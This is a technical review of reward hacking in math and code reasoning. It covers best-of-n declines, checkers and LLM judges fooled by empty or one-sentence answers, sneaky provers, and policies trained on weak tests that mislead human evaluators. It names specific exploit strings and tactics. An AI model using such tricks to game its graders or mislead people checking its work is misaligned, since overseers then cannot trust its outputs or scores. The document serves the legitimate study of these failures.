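| 60 | 95% | 85% | 11% |
| 100 | 99% | 81% | 18% |
| 400 | 100% | 45% | 55% |

Accuracy peaks at about 64 samples. At first, extra samples help mostly by making the pool more likely to contain a right answer. Once nearly every pool contains one, extra samples can only make the flaw more likely to appear.

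Making the flaw ten times rarer moves the peak only to about 108 samples, but accuracy reaches 97% there and is still 92% at 400. An experiment that stopped at 128 samples would show almost no decline, even though the flaw is still there.

The peak also depends on how hard the problem is. With the original $\varepsilon$, accuracy peaks at about 8 samples on a problem that the policy solves half the time. On a problem that it solves once in 200 tries, accuracy peaks at about 250 samples and reaches only 43%. A benchmark curve averages over easy and hard problems, so it can keep rising even after accuracy on the easy ones has started to fall because the reward model is choosing among too many samples.

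The model predicts that accuracy eventually falls to zero because flawed answers score higher than every right one. This is too pessimistic. A real reward model also gives some right answers its very highest scores, so accuracy can level off instead.

### Curves from real reward models

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw with their GSM8K verifier beyond 400 samples fits this pattern. They also found that taking a vote on the final answer among the verifier's top-ranked solutions made a large pool more useful, with little extra compute. Voting worked best among only the top three to five solutions when there were 100 samples, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200.

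The toy model suggests why this works. At 400 samples, the chance of more than one flawed answer in the pool is about 19%. In a majority vote among the top three, two right answers outvote a single flawed one, so accuracy is at least 81% instead of 45%. With the top five, it's at least 95%. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) counts before scoring, discarding answers that appear rarely and then ranking the rest by reward. With a small Qwen policy, this method matched ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500 and AIME problems.

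Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the policy and the verifier separately. A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics to tell a given policy's good solutions from its bad ones. If so, we should expect a big enough pool of samples to contain wrong solutions that satisfy those heuristics.

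Lightman and colleagues searched much larger pools with much stronger reward models, built on GPT-4. On MATH500, a subset of MATH, their ORM did only slightly better than majority vote. Their PRM beat both at every pool size, with a lead that grew as the pool did, and reached 78.2%. It also regularly found correct solutions to problems that the policy solved only a few percent of the time, which majority vote can hardly ever do. A vote weighted by the PRM's scores brought no noticeable improvement, as we'd expect if rare high-scoring mistakes weren't lowering this PRM's accuracy much.

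The two reward models learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring steps instead of whole answers. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's was labeled by people and concentrated on wrong solutions that earlier versions had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM labeled the same solutions for new reward models. In best-of-500 selection, training on step labels beat training on whole-answer labels at every amount of data. Part of the ORM's weakness came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct. An ORM did noticeably better when its whole-solution labels came from the large PRM instead of an answer check.

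They also tried the original reward models on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 samples each:

| Exam | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The ORM beats majority vote overall, but only because of the AMC, a mathematics competition. Majority vote does better on all three AP exams. Each exam has only 45 to 84 questions, so a gap of 4 or 5 points on one of them is only a few questions.

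### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Accuracy on GSM8K also falls when more recent reward models choose among many samples. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST), accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which have 0.6 and about 1 billion parameters, and it was lower than with the older OASST model.

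Yu, Wu and Block attribute the fall to unusual answers, much as Gao and colleagues did. Their fix, which they call caution, estimates how unusual an answer is and lowers its score accordingly. It works in three steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and record the internal activations at one of its layers for typical answers. These are answers that the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems, and they need no labels.
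2. Train a small second network to predict those activations.
3. When choosing among new answers, measure how far the prediction is from the real activations. Subtract this error, times a weight $\lambda$, from the reward score.

The second network was trained only on typical answers, so it should predict the reward model's activations poorly on strange ones. Larger versions of this network fitted the activations more closely but gave worse final accuracy, apparently because they could also predict the activations for strange answers. Predicting a random network's activations instead of the reward model's worked much less well.

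| Method | GSM8K, peak → 512 samples | MATH-500, peak → 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline. The paper reports a 15.5% gain, but this is the relative difference between caution's peak accuracy and the reward model's final accuracy. At 512 samples, caution is 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model.

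In the other two columns, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), ignoring the reward score and picking the most typical answer worked best. Majority vote also favors typical answers, though in a different sense, and would have been useful to include in the main comparison.

Some of the measured decline may also come from formatting. The prompt instructed the policy to end with four hash signs and a number. In the paper's example of a fooled reward model, the top-ranked answer is wrong and also lacks this ending, and the penalty moves it from first place to 996th out of 1,000. If the checker reads only the number after the hash signs, it would also reject correct answers in other formats. The MATH-500 scores make this more likely, because they are about a quarter of the 51.9% that AceMath reports for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, and a 3-billion-parameter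 model shouldn't be that much worse. Many MATH answers are also expressions, which don't fit an instruction to end with a number.

Unfamiliar solutions can't fully explain these declines either. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on samples from the same policy they later searched. In *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the classifiers were also trained on the same kind of solutions they later ranked, and correctness still often rose and then fell. A large search selects the highest scores, which can be wrong even when the reward model was trained on many similar solutions.

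The post also tested a deliberately bad reward model, which followed a weak classifier's scores but slightly favored solutions that a stronger model rated as wrong. Correctness fell a lot before the weak classifier's average score changed much. When several candidates have almost the same score, a small bias can determine which one is chosen while barely changing the average score.

### One right answer against nine wrong ones

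An experimenter can put many wrong solutions into a small pool instead of sampling a large one to find convincing mistakes. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this with its benchmark, RewardMATH. Each problem has one right solution and nine wrong ones from various models, and the reward model passes only if it scores the right one above all nine. The older RewardBench has only one wrong solution per problem.

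AceMath gives results on both benchmarks. Its own best-of-8 test also included MATH500, so the three columns below use problems from the same source.

| Selector | RewardBench, one wrong solution | RewardMATH, nine wrong solutions | Best-of-8 on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% | 74.2% (later version) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1% | 34.0% | 76.5% |
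| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% | 79.0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% | 86.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6% | 57.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% | 86.6% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Majority vote | – | – | 83.1% |
| Random choice | 50% | 10% | – |
| Best possible choice | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |

The first four reward models score about 95% or more on RewardBench but only 20–37% on RewardMATH. The drop is partly because a model must win nine comparisons on RewardMATH and only one on RewardBench. But a model that won 95% of its comparisons independently would still win all nine 63% of the time. Unless their errors are spread very unusually, models scoring 20–37% win at most 84–90% of individual comparisons. The RewardBench pairs are therefore easier, probably because their correct solutions are human-written and shorter.

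Style can also make a reward model less accurate. Skywork's PRM has the lowest RewardBench score in the table, and AceMath suggests that human solutions leave out the intermediate steps that a PRM scores.

RewardMATH's ranking of the models is much closer to the best-of-8 results. The four models that scored below 40% all did worse than majority vote wherever AceMath tested them, and the four above 50% all did better. But RewardMATH scores don't estimate how often a reward model fails in practice. AceMath-72B-RM fails on 31% of RewardMATH problems, yet in best-of-8 it picked a wrong answer on only about 6% of the MATH500 problems where at least one sample was right. A natural pool of samples often has several right solutions, and the reward model only has to score one of them highest.

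When language models acted as judges of ten solutions, most gave right and wrong solutions the same score, according to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Because a tie doesn't count as a win, most judges outside the GPT-4 family ended up close to zero, well below random choice.

### When the reward model prunes unfinished solutions

Guided search uses the reward model to score partial solutions, whereas best-of-n uses it to score only complete ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studied a version called beam search. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the few with the highest scores. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

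They used two policies with 7 billion parameters and two kinds of reward model, a PRM and an outcome value model. An outcome value model learns only from final answers but estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to end in the right one. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the search's completed solutions was right, and compared it with the coverage of the same number of ordinary samples drawn without a reward model.

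With a single completed solution, guided search was well ahead of ordinary sampling, by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the PRM. That advantage was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, search with the value model fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. Guided search fell behind even though it used more computation than ordinary sampling, generating eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

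The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between guided search and ordinary sampling on MATH for the policy based on DeepSeekMath. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Reward model, completed solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
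| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang finished each partial solution several times and called it valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches with the value model, valid partial solutions were available at every step, but at some step the value model discarded them all. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a flawed partial solution can count as valid after one lucky completion.

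Choosing partly at random improved the selection, and on MATH more randomness gave larger gains. This reflects poorly on the value model, but selection here only has to keep one valid path among eight, and a random choice keeps a more varied set. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the completed version also helped, which suggests that unfinished solutions are harder to judge.

Comparing methods by coverage assumes that something, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, will later find the right solution in the pool. Without that, the reward model still has to choose and can be fooled, so these results don't show that ordinary sampling gives better answers to someone who needs only one. But guided search can lose a right answer before the final choice, and later voting can't recover it.

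### When the decline appears

Reward models that are better at mathematics can choose from larger pools of samples without an overall decline in accuracy, at least at the pool sizes tested so far. AceMath-72B-RM's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 72.6% with 8 samples to 74.4% with 128. The lead of Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept growing as the pools became far larger. The clearest declines come from small or early reward models: Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the LessWrong classifiers, and the models of around a billion parameters that Yu, Wu and Block tested. Some reward models also get worse within 32 samples on the MBPP-Plus programming problems in Frick, Li and colleagues' *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

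Studies seem to disagree about the effect of problem difficulty. Yu, Li and Wang found that guided search loses most on hard problems, while Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, found that verifiers help most on them. Singhi and colleagues used verifiers that write out a check of each solution before scoring it, and averaged the scores from up to 32 checks per solution. This method solved up to 30% more of the hardest MATH problems than majority vote. On the 2024 AIME, it nearly doubled majority vote's success rate, although the verifier had been trained only on easier problems.

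The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Majority vote does badly when right answers are rare, so even an imperfect verifier can improve on it. Coverage requires only one right answer among the samples, and in guided search the reward model can discard that answer at any step. Reward models do perform worse in absolute terms on hard problems. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) reports that on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, a Skywork PRM scores 70.8 on GSM8K problems and 21.0 on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

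Verification also uses computation that could generate more samples. On MATH, Singhi and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat majority vote's best result by 3.8%. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, both generated and verified the solutions. Verification then needed 4 times as much computation to match majority vote and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

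Other results from 2025 also show improvement with small pools of samples. Using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to choose the best of eight solutions gave benchmark averages of 69.3% for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 70.7% for a 72-billion-parameter one. AceMath reports averages of 63.3% and 68.2% for single answers from the same policies on those benchmarks. The PRM therefore added about 6 points for the weaker policy and 2.5 for the stronger one, which made fewer errors to begin with.

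Eight samples can't reveal a flaw that appears once in several thousand answers, and 128 usually can't either. A rising curve shows that the reward model is useful up to the largest pool tested. To detect a flaw that appears at rate $\varepsilon$, an experimenter needs to score on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to the same problem, or start with solutions chosen to be convincing but wrong.

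## What happens when a policy is trained against a model that judges whole answers?

Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Suppose one output in 500 contains a trick that the reward model overrates, and each training step raises the odds of that trick by 10%. After about 65 steps, half of all outputs contain it, and after 100 steps, more than 95% do. These numbers are invented, and real growth is less steady, but the example shows why a trick's rarity offers little protection. If the trick were ten times rarer, it would reach the same share of outputs only about 24 steps later, whereas best-of-n would need about ten times as many samples to find it.

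A trick that fools the reward model has to turn up at least once before training can reinforce it. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions per batch, so a trick that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear in most batches. GRPO then reinforces the trick most strongly on problems that the policy can't solve. If the trick gets a reward of 1 and the other seven answers get 0, the trick's standardized reward is about +2.6, compared with +1 for a right answer in a group that is half right. And if the trick works on every question, learning it on one problem makes it more common on all of them.

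### Reading the two curves

To catch this, experimenters train on the proxy reward and regularly compute gold for outputs from the same policy. When the proxy and the gold both simply accept or reject, the difference between their averages is

$$\text{proxy} - \text{gold} = \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

where FP is the share of outputs that the proxy wrongly accepts and FN the share that it wrongly rejects. The two errors can hide each other. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and its judge rejects a tenth of the right answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The proxy reward is then about 55%, below the true accuracy. If a trick that always works now replaces wrong answers in 6% of outputs, the proxy reward rises to about 61%. The two curves almost coincide, although one output in 17 is a trick. The sign to look for is therefore a change in the gap, which can come well before the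 proxy curve crosses above the gold.

The point in training when the reward model's score and gold accuracy diverge is also approximate. Huang and colleagues measured gold accuracy on 1,000 sampled questions at each saved checkpoint, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. When a reward model scores on its own scale, the gap between its score and gold accuracy is meaningless, so the sign of exploitation is still a fall in gold accuracy while the score rises.

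How easily a policy can fool a judge also depends on what the judge is given. A reward model without the reference answer has to work out whether a solution is right, which ought to be much harder than checking whether an answer matches the reference, as a learned checker does. A human judge usually has no reference and little time.

### Judges without the reference answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained policies to fool a reward model. This reward model, the verifier, was a small model from the GPT-4 family trained to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to GSM8K-style problems. The prompt assigned the policy, or prover, one of two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it scored highly.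 In each new round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included earlier provers' solutions, then trained new provers against it.

They also tried an attack closer to ordinary training, in which the prover's reward was only the verifier's score. They counted the attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. It kept succeeding until round 4 against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Against verifiers with a hundredth, none of their attacks with sneaky-only provers worked after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps. Learning from past attacks therefore made the reward model harder to exploit, and so did greater size, but a verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar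 to itself, though they can't rule out that badly chosen training settings were the cause.

Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while those from later rounds were mostly sound apart from a local flaw. In one example, the prover translates the problem's words into the wrong equation, the kind of error that got the 400-dollar solution its high score. The sneaky role makes the test artificial. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a version of this game as a baseline, and its prompt supplies the correct answer so that the sneaky prover can give a different one. Such runs show what a policy can find when it has to be wrong, but the attack that rewards only the verifier's score is better evidence about what happens when the policy isn't told to give wrong answers.

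In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared a learned reward for code with the tests used to train it. They had a language model write about 20 tests for each programming question and discarded those that a stronger model's program failed, which left 1.38 million tests for 87,000 questions. They then sampled programs and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs in which one program passed clearly more tests than the other. They trained three policies twice each, once on the reward model's scores and once on whether a program passed all the tests. The table gives average scores on standard coding benchmarks, which have their own tests.

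| Starting policy | Before training | Trained on reward model | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The two rewards differed most when used to train the base model. On HumanEval, a set of short functions, they did about equally well, raising its score from 61.6 to 83.5 and 84.1. On the harder completion tasks of BigCodeBench, training with the reward model lowered the score from 45.8 to 41.9, while training with the tests raised it to 48.6. Zeng and colleagues suggest reward hacking as the cause, and a policy that gets worse at hard tasks while training on a learned score fits that. But they don't report the reward model's scores next to a gold verdict during training, so readers can't check whether the two diverged. A simpler explanation is that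 the reward model, which had learned from programs by the Instruct version of the coder, may just have judged the base model's programs poorly.

The same reward model was more useful for reranking than for training. Using it to pick the best of 64 programs raised the average of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.2 to 57.8, while training against it raised the average by 0.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, since reranking uses 64 samples per question and the trained policy answers once. Still, Kim and colleagues' PPO runs on MATH500 also ended within a few points of each other, although the same reward models differed widely in how well they reranked answers.

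### Checkers that see the reference answer

Learned checkers are used because rule-based checkers reject too many correct answers. Huang and colleagues measured this using a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o judged which answers matched the reference. Three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, meaning that nearly every answer they accepted was right. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accepted, averaged 86%, 92% and 93%. The lowest figure was 78%, on the Skywork-OR1 dataset. One checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was written as π/4. On a broader dataset that includes physics and finance, recall was between 35% and 58%.

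They therefore had a learned checker recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. With a small off-the-shelf reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the checker, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when it trained on the rules alone.

To improve the checker further, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. This raised both its precision and its recall on the rejected answers. But about 450 steps into training a policy against it, the checker's reward surged while the gold reward did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and its benchmark accuracy collapsed. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged after about 400 steps. On the broader dataset, they diverged after about 200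 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training on the rules alone.

A table of best results can hide such a collapse. In the 450-step run, the policy's best checkpoint averaged 58.1% on the mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as in the run with the original checker.

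Huang and colleagues then tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of fake answer, using 471 problems. The table compares the four learned checkers that they also used in training. Precision and recall are for answers that the rules had rejected, and the next three columns give the share of fake answers each checker accepted. A false assurance is a sentence stating that the answer is correct.

| Checker | Precision / recall | Empty symbols | Gibberish | False assurance | Exploited in training? |
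|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 / 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | not seen |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | not seen |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | not seen |

Fine-tuning made the checker both more accurate and easier to exploit. Accuracy doesn't cause the weakness, because the other two checkers were even more accurate and neither was exploited in training. An accuracy test measures how well a checker judges genuine attempts at the problem, which almost never consist of a lone brace. A checker can get better at judging those attempts while its judgment of a lone brace stays the same or gets worse.

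How often a checker accepts fake answers is also a poor predictor of whether a policy will exploit it. Fine-tuning halved the checker's acceptance of gibberish, yet the policy still learned to exploit it with gibberish. The general-verifier accepted gibberish more often but wasn't exploited. A policy needs only one string that works reliably, and an average over many strings may miss it. A run without exploitation may also mean only that the policy hadn't found such a string yet.

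Prompts may explain part of the difference between the original and fine-tuned checkers. In the accuracy tests, the original checker received only the two answers, with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned checker also received the question, but its prompt had no such instruction.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the reference answer, yet the policy's responses shrank to under 30 tokens of text such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. They then tested ten such responses, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. The last column shows agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

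| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agrees with people better than the 7-billion one but accepts empty responses five times as often. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the larger model's prompt, the rate at which it accepted empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A capable judge that is given the question can solve it, and may then accept the response because its own solution matches the reference, even though the policy gave none. That would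 also explain why the larger model does worse. On the two sets of general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a judge often needs the question to assess answers to general reasoning tasks.

The repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, was trained on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model solutions that were cut down to their opening sentence and labelled as wrong. The repair also worked on phrases that weren't in the training data, with no visible loss of accuracy. But those phrases are fixed, and a policy keeps generating new ones during training.

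### Does it help if the checker gives its verdict directly?

xVerify, the checker that did best in Huang and colleagues' tests, is discriminative, meaning it gives a verdict without reasoning first. The other three checkers in that table are generative and write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this reasoning is the weak point, because a false assurance or fake explanation can lead the checker to the wrong conclusion. When they trained a policy with xVerify as the second checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was still at its highest, 21.7%, at step 550.

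Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the format is only part of the reason. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted most empty responses even when they gave a verdict directly. Having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. In both studies, the judges that were fooled least had trained on well over 100,000 answer-checking examples and gave their verdicts directly, so neither study can separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

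Huang and colleagues' gold has its own weakness because it relies on GPT-4o. They found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with two people's on 200 ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.93). But Zhao and colleagues found that on MATH, GPT-4o accepts 17.5% of empty responses, and 42.6% when the response is "Let's solve this problem step by step." Because such a gold can share the proxy's errors, the runs in which the proxy and gold curves split are better evidence than the runs in which they stayed together, and the true gaps may have been larger. The xVerify run is also supported by AIME results from a rule-based checker.

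### Human judges

People often judge a program by running a few quick tests, which a policy can learn to pass. In the programming half of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so the training signal wasn't a learned model. The gold measure was the full set of tests, about 34 per problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the policy wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

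After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although correctness had barely changed. On problems where both versions of the policy were wrong, they approved 29.6% of the original policy's programs and 47.9% of the trained policy's. The trained policy wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. A policy trained on the full set of tests misled people far less often.

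The size of this effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that roughly a third of the programming problems were cut off before the end. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues retrained a policy only for the other half of the study, which asks questions about long stories. With the full stories restored and a newer base model, the exploitation disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't retrain the programming policy or repeat the human tests, so the programming result hasn't failed a replication, but its setup made it unnecessarily hard to solve the problems honestly.

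Kirchner and colleagues' human tests also make the students' errors harder to interpret. Their contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, got worse from round to round at judging the sneaky prover's work, though this comes from a pilot with design flaws. But the contractors also got worse at judging a policy trained only on whether its final answer was right. That policy was never rewarded for convincing anyone, yet its solutions grew long and strange, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Hard optimization alone can therefore lower human accuracy, without any exploitation of the judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the full set of tests is the best evidence that hard optimization was not the only cause.

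## What do process reward models respond to, and how do policies exploit it?

A solution that reaches a wrong answer must contain a wrong step, so a reward model that scores every step should be harder to fool than a judge that gives one verdict. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues tested this by editing solutions to see which changes move the score, searching for text that raises the scores of wrong solutions, and training policies on the scores.

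The tests covered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with 7 billion parameters, and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion. The Qwen model estimates whether each step is correct, while the Skywork models estimate the chance that the solution succeeds, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Only the Qwen model went through every test. For Skywork, the editing results come from the 7-billion-parameter model and the training results from the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

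### Edits that should and should not change the score

The solutions came from ProcessBench. A language model edited each one in eight ways, GPT-4o checked that each edit had the intended effect, and people reviewed the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5.

Four of the edits reword a step, lengthen it, shorten it or reorder its parts without changing the mathematics. The other four damage the solution or make it no longer match the question. For the Jeff and Brad problem, these would be deleting the question, replacing it with one about dog walkers, changing its 100 dollars to 60 while the solution still divides 100, or adding an assumption to the solution that the problem doesn't support.

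| Edit | Mean change, Qwen PRM | Mean change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Lengthen a step | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorten a step | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap the question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Alter the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Wording has little effect on either PRM's scores. A policy can't raise them just by making its steps wordier, although chat reward models often give longer responses higher scores.

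The Qwen PRM reacts strongly to altered numbers and invented assumptions. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so a 0.85 drop in the mean requires at least 70% of the solutions to lose more than 0.5.

Skywork's smaller score drops are harder to interpret, because a score can't fall by more than its starting value and Skywork's may have started lower. In the paper's example of an invented assumption, the edited step in a remainder problem assumes without support that a and b are both greater than 20, then continues the calculation. The calculation may still end in the right answer, so a model's score should change little if it estimates the chance of success.

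The paper's text and table conflict on swapped questions. According to the text, the Qwen PRM misses mismatches between question and solution, while Skywork shows the opposite pattern. In the table, swapping the question lowers the Qwen PRM's score by 0.32 and Skywork's by only 0.20. Both could be true if the Qwen PRM lowered some scores to near zero and left many others unchanged, which its standard deviation of 0.35 allows. One plot's caption also describes the Qwen PRM as missing invented assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with a mean drop of 0.78.

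### Searching for text that raises the score

Because ordinary edits don't show what an optimizer could find, Tiwari and colleagues used each PRM's gradients to search for a string of tokens that would raise the average score of eight wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They then added the string to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems to test whether it generalized. These are the results for strings of 100 tokens.

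| PRM | 2024 solutions, before → after | 2025 solutions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The strings that worked on the small Skywork model consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They tripled the scores of solutions to problems not used in the search. Small changes to the string didn't spoil the effect, which makes the weakness easier to exploit because a policy wouldn't have to find one exact wording.

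The larger Skywork model's scores barely changed, and the Qwen PRM's scores fell even with the best string the search found. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might find a string that raises the Qwen PRM's scores. The averages are also noisy because each covers only eight solutions. With no tokens added, the Qwen PRM's average score was 0.658 for one group of eight and 0.287 for the other.

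The search was also more constrained than a policy in training, which can leave out a wrong step. The search could add text to a wrong solution but had to keep the wrong step. The Qwen PRM scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the wrong step keeps the solution's score low whatever text surrounds it.

### Two policies, two exploits

In the AIME training mentioned in the first section, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 problems against two PRMs.

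As the policy trained against the small Skywork PRM, its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that looked like mathematics but were wrong.

Training against the Qwen PRM raised the reward to 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy then answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

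That sentence contains no error, and a person labeling steps would probably approve it too. A response with only one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score, so it gets the maximum score. The PRM judged the step accurately, and the mistake was to use the absence of wrong steps as a measure of whether the problem was solved. Zhao and colleagues had tried almost the same sentence on judges that give one verdict per answer, and it did produce wrong verdicts there.

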